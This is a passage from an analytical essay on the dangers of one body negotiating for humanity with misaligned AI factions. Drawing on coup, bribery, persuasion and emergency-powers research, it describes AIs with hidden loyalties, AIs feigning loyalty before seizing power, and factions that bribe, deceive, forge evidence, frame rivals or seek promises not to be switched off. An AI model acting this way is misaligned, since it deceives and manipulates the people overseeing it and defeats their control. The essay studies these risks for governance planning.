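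Splitting the monitoring among several organisations did not reliably solve the problem, because it was then harder to hold any of them responsible. Sania and colleagues chose systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or controlling information, so we can't infer from their study how often monitoring leads to abuse. But their findings are a reason to doubt that sharing the work among several agencies would be enough to make a negotiator safe.

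### Punishing people who make them

The harder side deals are to detect, the harsher the punishment has to be. Suppose a faction offers someone a payment *s*, the chance of detection is *d*, and anyone caught loses the payment and suffers a penalty worth *F*. A person who goes purely by expected value will refuse only if

$$F \ge \frac{1-d}{d}\,s.$$

If the faction offers $10 million and the negotiator catches 90% of side deals, a penalty worth a little over $1 million is enough to deter a defector. If it catches only 10%, the penalty has to be as bad as losing $90 million. Few people have that much to lose, so the negotiator would have to rely on long prison sentences. A faction that needs only one defector can also keep raising its offer. The negotiator then has to choose between harsher penalties and closer surveillance, and either makes it more dangerous.

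The draft agreement leaves domestic penalties to each country. Scher and colleagues say these should be proportionate but may need to be severe, and point to the fines and prison terms in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might explore extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at everyone's expense. Their definitions also require the parties to presume that any unauthorised project that breaks the limits on training is aiming for superintelligence.

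The agreement would allow sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes against other countries, though normally only after sanctions and other pressure had failed. Any member could act on credible evidence, even against a country that had never signed, and the council would review the action afterwards. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also defends military force, on the grounds that saving the human race would justify limited action or even war.

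That defence is much weaker for a negotiator, because building superintelligence might kill everyone, whereas many side deals would only get humans worse terms. A negotiator that could bomb a country for making its own deal would usually have far more power than the deal justified. Leaders could also easily abuse a domestic ban on side deals. Almost everyone who uses an AI gives it something and gets something back, so a prosecutor could find a suspicious exchange in the records of nearly any politician.

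### Paying AI factions and binding successors

An AI has little reason to trust a negotiator that must ask someone else for the computing power it has promised. But companies, hospitals and armies want computing power too, and whoever controls enough of it can reward friends with it and deny it to opponents. The negotiator could also favor its friends when distributing the gains from a bargain. If a faction provided new medicines or technologies, for example, the negotiator would have to decide who got them first. It might also be able to fund itself from its deals, and governments would then lose one of the simplest ways to restrain it, which is control over its budget.

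MIRI's council would pay for its own institutions, so the agreement would create no separate source of income. The technical body would still allocate computing resources, since it could allow larger training runs for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles and would approve the movement of chips. One safeguard could be adapted from Redwood Research's proposal to pay AIs through a foundation. Separate trustees could hold the computing power and release it only when the terms of a ratified agreement allowed. The negotiator could then make a credible promise without controlling the computing power itself.

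Many things an AI might want, such as a right to keep running, are worth little if the next government can take them away. This gives a negotiator a reason to bind its successors, which officers who want to stay in power could use as an excuse to make themselves hard to remove. The result could be lock-in, an arrangement that later generations cannot change.

The draft agreement would last indefinitely. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and members could still attack it if it then pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues have a sensible reason for these terms, since one departure could restart the race. Their rules for amendments are harder to defend. The council can amend the agreement by consensus, while everyone else may only make recommendations. With only two members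 on the council, Washington and Beijing could change the rules together fairly easily, but any other country would find it almost impossible to change them.

An AI could trust a negotiator's commitments even if the people who made them can be removed from office. New governments usually honour their predecessors' debts, and a negotiator could likewise make particular payments binding while leaving voters or governments free to dismiss its officers. MIRI's Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and the council could recall the holder at any time. Keeping commitments separate from officeholders works less well if the AI wants a permanent say in government, which is a good reason for the mandate to forbid granting one.

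### MIRI's defence, and how far it reaches

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", because officials could misuse centralised AI infrastructure, monitoring and the tracking of researchers. They give three replies. First, they think the risk is much greater without an agreement. A private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if anyone managed to align it, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology. Second, states already have many of the powers needed to enforce the agreement, though some would be new. The American government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Third, multilateral control, narrowly defined authority and transparency could limit abuse.

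The first reply is the most important, but it does not apply to a negotiator. If a ban works, the officials who enforce it have no superintelligence to seize. A negotiator would exist only because powerful AIs already did, and its officers would be in regular contact with those AIs. The officers might become the handful of people Scher and colleagues worry about.

The second reply goes further. If states already have most of the powers needed to ban one technology, banning it adds less to state power than the long list of inspections suggests. This argument applies to much of what a negotiator would do to trace chips. But a negotiator would combine powers in a new way. In the United States, separate agencies spy, license exports and inspect reactors, and none of them also bargains with what it polices and decides who gets the proceeds.

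Authority is also easier to define narrowly for a ban. The draft forbids training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and an inspector can estimate that number. The Director-General still has some discretion, and can change the thresholds or the boundaries of forbidden research for thirty days if delay would be dangerous. A negotiator would need discretion in almost everything it did, because no formula can determine whether to accept a faction's offer or which humans should bear the burden.

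So MIRI's defence covers little more than those powers of a negotiator that resemble an arms inspector's. A negotiator might still be less dangerous than the alternative, but its supporters would have to show that separately.

### How its officers could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three factors that would make it easier for a few people to take over a country if AI surpassed the best human experts in areas such as hacking, weapons development and political strategy. The paper focuses mostly on heads of state, generals and the leaders of AI companies, but the three factors also apply to a negotiator's staff.

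One risk is *AI that is loyal to institutional leaders*. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. An AI workforce could do the same jobs while obeying one person. A negotiator would have good reasons to automate, because AI factions can act very quickly and no human staff could read enough messages to find every side deal. But it would lose investigators who might refuse to open a file on an opposition leader, or might tell a journalist about the order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also point out that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use. With cheap AI labour, leaders could use those powers much more widely, or selectively against their opponents. They could easily use a broad law against side deals in this way.

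AI systems could also have *secret loyalties*, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. A company executive, for example, might have ordered one generation of AIs to build the loyalty into the next. A negotiator would probably use AIs to assess offers and search for side deals. If a senior technical officer had tampered with them, they could report other people's deals but not the officer's own, and give the rest of the staff subtly bad advice. Outsiders would struggle to catch this if their own AIs were much weaker. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make that argument about a single centralised AI project, where even the AIs doing the audit might share the hidden loyalty.

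The last is *exclusive access to powerful capabilities*, which the negotiator's job comes close to providing. An officer who alone could talk to a faction could use its abilities without building or owning an AI. In return for extra computing power, the faction might find weaknesses in military software or plan a campaign against the officer's rivals. The officer would then be making the kind of side deal they were responsible for preventing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar strongly advise against giving any single actor sole access to dangerous capabilities, and want several trusted bodies to share and monitor them. For a negotiator, that means nobody should meet a faction alone.

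The three reinforce one another. In one of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's fictional scenarios, the head of a centralised American project replaces its researchers with obedient AIs, has those AIs build secret loyalties into the systems that the military uses, and then sends combat robots to surround the White House. A negotiator's director could do something similar, although the first AIs the director used might belong to a faction with plans of its own. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that someone could stage a successful coup with AIs that were only pretending to be loyal, and hold power until the AIs seized it. They think people are less likely to attempt this with AIs that are obviously misaligned. That offers some protection here, since a negotiator would know that the faction was misaligned, but an ambitious officer might still take the risk.

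The report came out in April 2025 and its argument concerns AI far more advanced than what existed then, so it can't establish how likely any of this is. It has limited but relevant historical support. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar believe that good safeguards could make the danger very small. Many people who would seize power if it were easy would not work for years to create the opportunity, so removing easy opportunities might prevent most attempts.

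Several of their safeguards would suit a negotiator. It could use AI systems from more than one supplier, keep records of every use, and let legislators from all major parties inspect them. Separate organisations could handle talks, investigations and payments. The negotiator also needn't develop AI itself, which would avoid some of the dangers of a centralised project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also suggests preparing detailed plans for responding to an internal power grab and setting up a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. That team would be of little use in a negotiator if it could report only to the director.

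### Becoming a world government by default

A body could also gain enormous power without anyone plotting a coup. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could gain power this way. It is a short note that its author calls closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications.

Suppose developers know how to align an AI with whatever goals they choose. The project must then decide whose judgement the AI will follow when its written principles are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI can do AI research, it may set off an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI faster and faster until they reach superintelligence. Unless others intervened quickly, the project could then get far enough ahead to automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other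 military power. That would in effect make the board a world government, and it alone would decide whether to share its power or give it back.

How likely this is depends on how fast and how far the intelligence explosion goes, how much the project can do without outsiders, and who runs it. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its government starts out far stronger and can take it over. A project run by one government faces less of a threat at home, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until it shared its AI. A coalition of governments is harder to stop this way, because it would have more military power and might include the entire chip supply chain.

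Forethought nevertheless tentatively suggests that the possibility of a world government is a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies, because its members could oppose any one of them that became authoritarian. It also favours benefits for countries outside the coalition, and fixed voting shares so that no country could gain control by rapidly increasing its population. It presents these only as considerations to weigh against others.

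The argument assumes aligned AI, so it doesn't apply directly to a negotiator dealing with misaligned AI factions. The negotiator would have to offer a faction something in exchange for its help, and the faction could withdraw that help once it no longer needed what was offered. A board that depended on such an AI might have formal authority but little real control. But if the help was valuable enough, and nobody else could get it, a negotiator might still become far more powerful than any government for a while.

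The point about outside checks applies even more strongly to a negotiator that spoke for all of humanity, because no other country would be left to threaten it or cut off its supplies. The checks would all have to come from inside, from members who could veto its agreements, courts that could stop it and governments that kept some forces of their own. Forethought also recommends making the first arrangement explicitly temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate after some years, as the countries that founded the satellite organisation Intelsat did. That is sensible advice for governing something nobody understands well, but an AI faction would dislike dealing with a temporary negotiator unless its existing promises would still hold after it was changed or replaced.

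AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, describes how a small group might behave in this position. In the ending where humans stay in control, an Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down the leading AI company. The US president then forces several competitors to hand over most of their computing power, raising the company's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The committee, which now includes five to ten executives and five to ten officials, among them the president, decides what the AIs may do. Some members fantasise about taking over the world, but none of them acts on it, partly because they fear their allies or the AIs would betray them. To keep one another in check, they require the whole committee to approve any change to the AIs' instructions, and every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AIs.

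This is fiction, so it provides no evidence about what a real committee would do, and its ending is explicitly not a recommendation. It does illustrate how protecting committee members from each other can fail to protect everyone else from the committee. Shared logs could stop one member from plotting against the rest, but the public can't read them, and nothing in the arrangement would stop the members from agreeing to keep power for themselves.

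The group behind the scenario, AI Futures Project, recommends something rather different in *AI 2040*, where the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan includes more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries.

### What emergency powers have done to democracies

Governments would probably create a strong negotiator in a crisis, perhaps after an AI faction made its first serious threat. The closest historical parallel is when democracies have declared states of emergency, which let leaders bypass some of the usual limits on their power.

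Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the chance of erosion were 4% without an emergency, for example, it would be 7% during one. This is a large relative increase, but it doesn't mean that most emergencies destroy democracy.

Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) describes an earlier version of the political scientists' analysis. They used the V-Dem Institute's measure of democracy, which relies on assessments by more than 3,000 experts, to identify 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. They then compared these with records of declared emergencies, controlling for factors such as economic development and inequality. In that version, the increase was 59%. Both versions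 cover sixty democracies over the same years, so the exact figure seems to depend on the details of the analysis. The political scientists also found that where a serious decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy later collapsed in 86% of cases.

None of this proves that emergency powers cause the damage. A leader who already intends to dismantle democracy may declare an emergency as a first step. A war or an attempted coup may also both weaken a democracy and lead to a state of emergency, and controlling for wealth and inequality would not account for that. Lührmann and Rooney (2019) acknowledge this problem in *When Democracy has a Fever*, where they compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of serious illness and can also make it worse.

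Their example of Turkey shows why the two are hard to separate. After the failed coup of 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. The emergency plainly gave him useful tools, but it is harder to know how much he would have done without it, since the coup attempt had already given him a reason to act against his opponents.

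Rooney's *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* tries to get closer to cause and effect, using data on 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments since 1816. It compares constitutions by how specific they are, on the assumption that specificity affects the strength of a leader's emergency powers but has no other connection to conflict. It finds that stronger emergency powers give leaders an incentive to stir up international conflict. The result depends on that assumption, and countries with very specific constitutions may differ in other ways that affect conflict. The study also concerns conflict between states, not the erosion of democracy. But it suggests that a negotiator's officers would have a reason to exaggerate the danger or let talks drag on, because they would lose much of their power if relations with the AI factions became peaceful.

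Other research suggests that formal emergency powers may not be the main danger. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism could harm democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a more populist style of politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. Leaders can also get around formal declarations. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that India's president issued so many orders at the government's initiative that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A study that counts declared emergencies can miss cases like that.

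All this evidence comes from national governments, which still had foreign critics, rival powers and places for dissidents to flee to. A negotiator for all humanity might have none of these, so its record could easily be worse. But governments could design it in advance with these dangers in mind, which few countries do in the middle of an emergency. An expiry date would be a natural safeguard, but ending the negotiator's legal authority would not be enough if the growth of the security apparatus causes most of the damage. Governments would also have to plan how to delete its files, dismiss its investigators and shut down the AI systems that had been reading people's messages.

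## Could an AI faction buy or deceive the negotiator?

A single negotiator could do great harm even if none of its officers wanted to rule. An AI faction might pay them to accept a bad deal, or mislead them about what they were accepting. It might also influence who gets the job. Whether one negotiator is an easier target than thousands of separate people depends on which method the faction uses.

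### Buying a committee for almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that letting several people decide instead of one can make bribery cheaper. This can undermine an obvious precaution, since a briber would seem to need more money to influence a group than one person.

Suppose the negotiator has a board of five members who decide by majority, and a faction wants them to approve a deal that would leave each member worse off by 10, in money or anything else they care about. The faction offers to pay each member 11 for a decisive yes vote, meaning the deal would have failed without it, and a token sum for any other yes vote.

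If exactly two of the other four members vote yes, the fifth member's vote decides the outcome. Voting yes then brings that member 11 and loses them 10, which is better than the zero from voting no. If the others split any other way, the fifth vote doesn't change the outcome, so the member gains the token sum by voting yes. Every member reasons like this, so all five vote yes. No single vote was decisive, so the faction keeps its promise by paying only five token sums, while the members lose 50 between them. A single official who stood to lose 10 would have demanded more than 10.

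Discussion doesn't protect the members, because each would still gain by breaking an agreement to vote no. The trick also works on a committee of any size and with any majority short of unanimity. If the deal needs all five votes, every yes vote is decisive and the price rises to 55, but a single member can then block good deals as well as bad ones. If some members would never take a bribe, the rule can require fewer votes. With one such member out of five, requiring four votes makes the other four decisive and brings the price to 44, and nobody has to know who the honest member is.

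The faction must also be able to see how each member voted. With a secret ballot it can only reward the outcome, so it has to offer three members a little over 10 each, or about 33 in all. But a secret ballot also stops the public from seeing who voted for the bad deal. Suppose a member seen voting for it loses a further 4, perhaps through a lower chance of reappointment. With open voting, the faction has to compensate all five members for that loss, at a cost of about 20. With a secret ballot, the public can only punish the whole board, so each member loses 14 if the deal passes. The faction then has to compensate three of them, at a cost of about 42.

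With these numbers, a secret ballot is the better protection until the personal cost of a bad vote passes 15. Above that, bribing the board costs the same under either system, and open voting lets the public remove only the members who supported the deal. Dal Bó adds in a footnote that open voting would be better if the briber had a spy who could see the secret votes. A faction that is good at hacking may well see them, so a board that wants a secret ballot should probably vote on paper.

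### Would anyone believe the faction's promise?

Dal Bó assumes that committee members believe the briber will pay. That is reasonable for a large company that wants to keep its reputation because it expects to deal with many legislatures. An AI faction might have no record of paying anyone, and it might not need a good reputation among humans for long.

Members' doubts about whether the faction would pay give the board only limited protection, because the faction doesn't expect to pay the 11 anyway. If members see only a one-in-four chance that it would keep its word, it can promise 45 for a decisive vote. That promise is worth a little over 11 to them, so they all vote yes as before, and the larger promise costs the faction nothing. The faction could also leave the money with a trusted third party, as Redwood Research proposed that humans do when paying AIs, and collect almost all of it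 afterwards. Members' doubts matter more under unanimity, where the faction would owe the full amount, or when it promises something it can't hand over in advance, such as a privileged place in a future it controls.

Competition between AI factions could make the negotiator's members more expensive to bribe. In Dal Bó's model, an almost-free bribe no longer works when a second briber competes, but it can still work if competing costs the rival even a little. A rival also can't compete with an offer it doesn't know about, so the secrecy that protects the negotiator's bargaining position could make its members cheaper to bribe.

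Dal Bó suggests that bribes like these may help explain why American interest groups seem to receive benefits worth far more than they spend, around 10,000 times more by one estimate in the paper. That doesn't show that anyone has made such offers, and it would be hard to explain them to several officials without causing an argument. An AI that could hold five private conversations at once might do this more easily.

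*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) finds that the cheapest way to guarantee a result is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority. Each member accepts because the proposal looks certain to pass anyway. The total cost falls if the committee is larger, voting is open, or members vote one after another, and rises if a larger majority is required or members have different interests. An assembly of nearly two hundred governments that voted aloud in turn and decided by simple majority could therefore be cheap to buy, unless its members disagreed a great deal.

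### Leaders who answer to few people

The price also depends on whose support the officials need. *A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) models a trade in which one government gives another foreign aid in return for a change in policy. The leader who receives the aid has to compensate supporters who dislike the concession. A leader with few supporters can pay them privately, but one with many has to rely more on public goods, such as roads or schools, which makes it harder to compensate them. For example, if a concession costs each supporter $100, a dictator who depends on 1,000 people can keep them loyal with $100,000, while a leader who depends on 10 million voters would need $1 billion.

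In the model, both governments' leaders gain from the trade and the recipient country's citizens lose. A director who formally spoke for all of humanity could be in the dictator's position if a few ministers controlled the appointment, because an AI faction would only have to satisfy those ministers. Ratification by a large and varied body would make the director more expensive to buy. But governments that negotiate separately have the same weakness, since a faction that can approach any of them will probably start with one whose leader answers to very few people.

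The United Nations Security Council provides a test of whether outsiders pay for this kind of influence. Its members are supposed to act for every country in the UN. Five have permanent seats, and ten others serve two-year terms and can't be re-elected immediately. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, examined American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, using 5,425 observations, each covering one country in one year. They compared each country's aid while it was on the Council with its aid at other times, and adjusted for changes that affected all countries or whole regions.

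"How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" estimated that joining the Council raised a country's American aid by 59% and its UN aid by 8%. Both estimates are uncertain, because the American figure is statistically significant only at the 10% level and the UN figure could easily be due to chance.

The timing of the aid is more convincing. Kuziemko and Werker divided the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. Members received essentially nothing extra from the United States in the quietest years, but almost 170% more in the busiest ones. When they also controlled for income, which meant losing over a quarter of their observations, the increase in busy years fell to about 110%. Countries campaign for their seats years in advance, so they could hardly have arranged to serve during a crisis. Aid also rose in the year a country was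 elected and returned to roughly its old level soon after the country's term ended. If membership had only drawn attention to a poor country's needs, the extra aid would probably not have stopped so quickly.

*Foreign aid funnel?* ran a harder test on later findings about the same question. It shuffled the years in which countries served on the Council and checked how often the shuffled data produced results as strong as the real data did. The findings largely held up.

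It is less clear that this aid harms the recipient countries. Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring (2018), in *Geopolitics, Aid, and Growth*, found that aid did significantly less for growth if donors had committed it while the country was on the Council. That fits the idea that the money benefits leaders more than citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had gone further, arguing that Council members suffer politically and economically because they receive aid in exchange for votes. Bashir and Lim (2013), in *Misplaced Blame*, re-examined the data and found that they did not support this explanation.

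Kuziemko and Werker measured aid rather than votes, so they can't show that the money changed any decision. Their results suggest that the United States was willing to pay for quite limited influence. By one index they cite, each temporary member had less than 0.2% of the Council's voting power. An official who controlled every agreement with AI factions would have far more to sell. The United States also punished Yemen by cutting its aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq. Dal Bó's model leaves out threats, which an AI faction might find cheaper than bribes.

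### One person to bribe, or thousands

Whether separate human bargainers would be harder to buy depends on how many of them the faction needs. Suppose each would accept a bribe with probability *x*, independently of the others. If the faction needs only one of *n* people, its chance of success is

$$1-(1-x)^n,$$

but if it needs all of them, its chance is only $x^n$. With a 1% chance per person and 100 people who could each leak a rival's plans, the faction has a 63% chance of finding someone who will. With a 50% chance per government and ten governments that must all promise not to switch it off, it has less than a 0.1% chance of bribing its way to the promise.

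If an exclusive negotiator is corruptible with probability *x*, the faction has that same chance of buying secrets or computing power, which any one holder could otherwise sell, or a concession that otherwise needs everyone's consent. The negotiator would therefore help protect humans against the sale of secrets or computing power, provided it could stop side deals, but it would make the concession easier to buy. This calculation probably understates the risk of a single negotiator, because *x* would rise if the faction could spend its entire budget on one target. Employers have sometimes bribed the few union officials who spoke for thousands of workers.

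### Persuading someone whose job is to listen

A deceived negotiator may be harder to detect than a bribed one. There is no payment for an auditor to find, and the negotiator will defend the deal sincerely.

Current AI systems are better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI, and rated it again. In the first two experiments, AI moved them 13.9 points further towards its side than a non-political chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, and 9.7 after practising against the AI and seeing what it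 would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests an easy precaution, which is for a negotiator to accept only brief messages from a faction and take its time over each one. Officials could still be persuaded, since the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as the best human group.

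Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for its subject to come up, rather than raising it in a conversation people have agreed to have. They recruited registered voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to a custom-built chatbot. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever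 a conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot shifted attitudes toward a policy by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. When people were simply asked whether they supported a payment of $1,500 a month, the estimated shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could easily have been zero. Hidden persuasion was weak largely because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage conversations about the economy, 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the chatbot mention the policy.

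This is a serious disadvantage for a single negotiator. A faction trying to influence millions of scattered people would have to wait for the subject to come up, or raise it and risk putting them off. A negotiator has to discuss what the faction wants to discuss, perhaps for weeks. The negotiator's officers would be much more like the people in the openly persuasive conversation, except that they would expect the other side to mislead them.

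*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so a method that changed more minds did not necessarily produce more signatures. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 people chose among five books. When an AI actively steered them towards a sponsored book, 61% picked one, compared with 41% when it steered them subtly and 22% when they used ordinary search. Both results matter to a board that relies on AI advisers to compare offers, although choosing a book takes much less thought than approving a treaty.

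### How far do these results carry over to trained negotiators?

None of these experiments tested whether AI could persuade professional negotiators about a decision that was theirs to make. Officials might resist better because they know the subject and can consult colleagues before they reply. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

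Research on political elites gives some reason to doubt that they respond very differently from ordinary citizens. Kertzer compared experiments run on both groups and found a statistically significant difference in their responses in only 19 of 162 comparisons. That result survived many of the checks in Guntermann and Lenz (2022), *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that the groups respond identically, especially if few politicians took part, and the experiments weren't about persuasion by AI. Still, the results make it risky to assume that an experienced official would be immune to something that works on everyone else.

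Delay may be better protection than experience. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A mandatory wait before ratification might therefore undo much of the effect of one conversation, but it would help less if the faction could keep talking to the people who would vote, or if the negotiator had to decide quickly.

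The experiments probably understate the danger from an AI faction capable of takeover. The models in them were not nearly that capable, and most of the discussions were about policies that people could look up for themselves. A negotiator would often have to judge claims about the AIs' own abilities and plans, and the factions might be almost the only experts on those.

### Which faction is lying?

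The negotiator can't count on rival factions to expose one another's lies. Suppose one faction accuses another of preparing to sabotage a power grid and hands over computer logs as proof. The accused faction says the logs are forged. The negotiator learns almost nothing from the accusation or the denial alone, because a faction that wants to weaken its rival could make the accusation whether or not it was true, and the rival could deny it either way.

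The logs are useful only if they would be hard to forge. Say the negotiator starts at even odds, and would always find genuine logs convincing. If the accuser could make a convincing forgery with probability *f*, the chance that the accusation is true after the negotiator sees convincing logs is

$$\frac{1}{1+f}.$$

The negotiator can be about 95% confident if only 5% of attempted forgeries would succeed, but only 56% confident if 80% would. A faction that knew much more about computers than the negotiator did might easily achieve an 80% success rate.

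The accused faction could help by pointing to a flaw in the logs. If it would catch 90% of otherwise convincing forgeries, and human engineers could check each flaw for themselves, logs that survived its scrutiny would raise the negotiator's confidence to 93%. But if it could also invent an equally convincing flaw in genuine logs 90% of the time, its objections would carry no information and the negotiator's confidence would stay at 56%. The value of the faction's scrutiny therefore depends on whether humans can check its arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, in which participants failed to notice false claims, give some reason to doubt that they can.

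The negotiator could ask for evidence that it can test, such as a software weakness that its own engineers can reproduce, and mix in questions whose answers it already knows. Paying for evidence is more dangerous, because a faction could earn the reward by framing its rivals. The negotiator should withhold most of the payment until it has checked the claim independently. Agreement between two rivals would normally be strong evidence, but it is weak evidence if they have secretly settled their differences and agreed on a story.

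If an AI faction tells three governments different stories, they can compare notes and catch the deception. A single negotiator could do the same by having several teams question each faction separately, and could probably afford better engineers than most governments or companies. But its mistakes could bind everyone, whereas if one company believes a lie, others may notice before the damage spreads. Dividing the job helps less if the same argument would fool everybody, which is more likely if they all rely on the same AI advisers. Thousands of separate bargainers are also an easier target when a faction needs only one gullible person.

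### Choosing who gets the job

A faction might prefer to influence who becomes the negotiator instead of corrupting an honest one later. It could donate to one candidate or forge a scandal about another, and the winner might know nothing about it.

Security Council elections suggest that this is harder than it sounds. If great powers could easily choose the temporary members, countries that depend on their aid would probably win more seats. Uzonyi (2025), in *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council*, notes that earlier researchers found little evidence that they do. Candidates need votes from most UN members, and the five permanent members have only five of those votes.

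Uzonyi finds that giving aid helps instead. In elections since 1960, countries that gave more foreign aid were more likely to win a seat, even after accounting for their wealth, population and level of democracy. Uzonyi suggests that donors look like good international citizens and that recipients feel they owe them something. Before winning a seat in 1998, the Netherlands handed out laminated cards advertising its aid figures. The study can't rule out every other difference between generous donors and other countries, but the pattern suggests a subtler strategy for an AI faction. It could give its preferred candidate's country new medicines or useful software to share with others, and let the candidate take the credit.

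The method of appointment would affect which tactics worked. A small appointing committee would be vulnerable to the bribes Dal Bó describes. A worldwide popular vote would be much harder to buy, and Velez and colleagues' results suggest that a faction couldn't easily win one by slipping arguments into everyday chatbot conversations. Open campaigning by AI might be more effective, if voters were willing to listen. A faction could also ignore the official negotiator and sign an agreement with a more willing group that claimed to represent everyone, as the United States did with a minority of Cherokees in the Treaty of New Echota.

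Many separate bargainers would be harder to influence this way, because the faction would have to place its people in hundreds of governments and companies to control them all. Placing one person in a single company might still be enough to steal a secret. A single negotiator could reduce this risk by drawing some board members by lot from a large pool shortly before talks began. The faction would then have little time to win them over, but they would also have little time to learn how to deal with it.

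## What happened when people gave one body the sole right to negotiate for them?

Nobody has bargained for all of humanity, but smaller groups have often given one body the sole right to bargain for them, usually because someone stronger could otherwise deal with their members one at a time. The American states did this when they faced European empires, as did European countries in trade, American workers with their employers, and the Cherokee Nation with the United States. The states, the European countries and the workers still have their single negotiators, and probably got some things they could not have got separately. The Cherokees' arrangement failed, despite having the harshest penalty for side deals, because the United States signed a treaty with people who had no authority to make one.

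### The American states

Before 1789, the thirteen American states belonged to a loose confederation. A state needed the consent of Congress to make a treaty, but Congress could not make the states obey the treaties it signed. Several states stopped British creditors from collecting debts that the 1783 peace treaty protected, and Britain gave this as a reason for keeping soldiers in forts on American territory. Spain closed the lower Mississippi to American trade and courted the western settlers who needed the river to reach their markets. James Wilkinson, a former general in Kentucky, secretly declared allegiance to Spain in 1787, hoping to gain trading privileges. He later took Spanish money while he was the most senior officer in the US Army.

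John Jay had run foreign affairs for Congress. In *The Federalist Papers*, essays urging New Yorkers to accept the proposed Constitution, he argued that this would get worse if the states drifted apart. He thought a single government would give other countries fewer good reasons for war and settle disputes more easily. Foreigners would know whether Americans were united and treat them accordingly. If the states split into three or four confederacies, one might lean towards Britain, another towards France and a third towards Spain, and they would be "perhaps played off against each other by the three".

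Jay did not think alliances between the confederacies would solve the problem. Each would have its own trade and treaties, he wrote in *Federalist 5*, so the South might be at war with the country the North most wanted as a friend. The confederacies would become "formidable only to each other". They might also invite foreign troops in for protection against their neighbours, and Jay warned that such troops are much easier to admit than to remove. An AI faction could be even harder to remove if one group of humans let it run their defences against another group.

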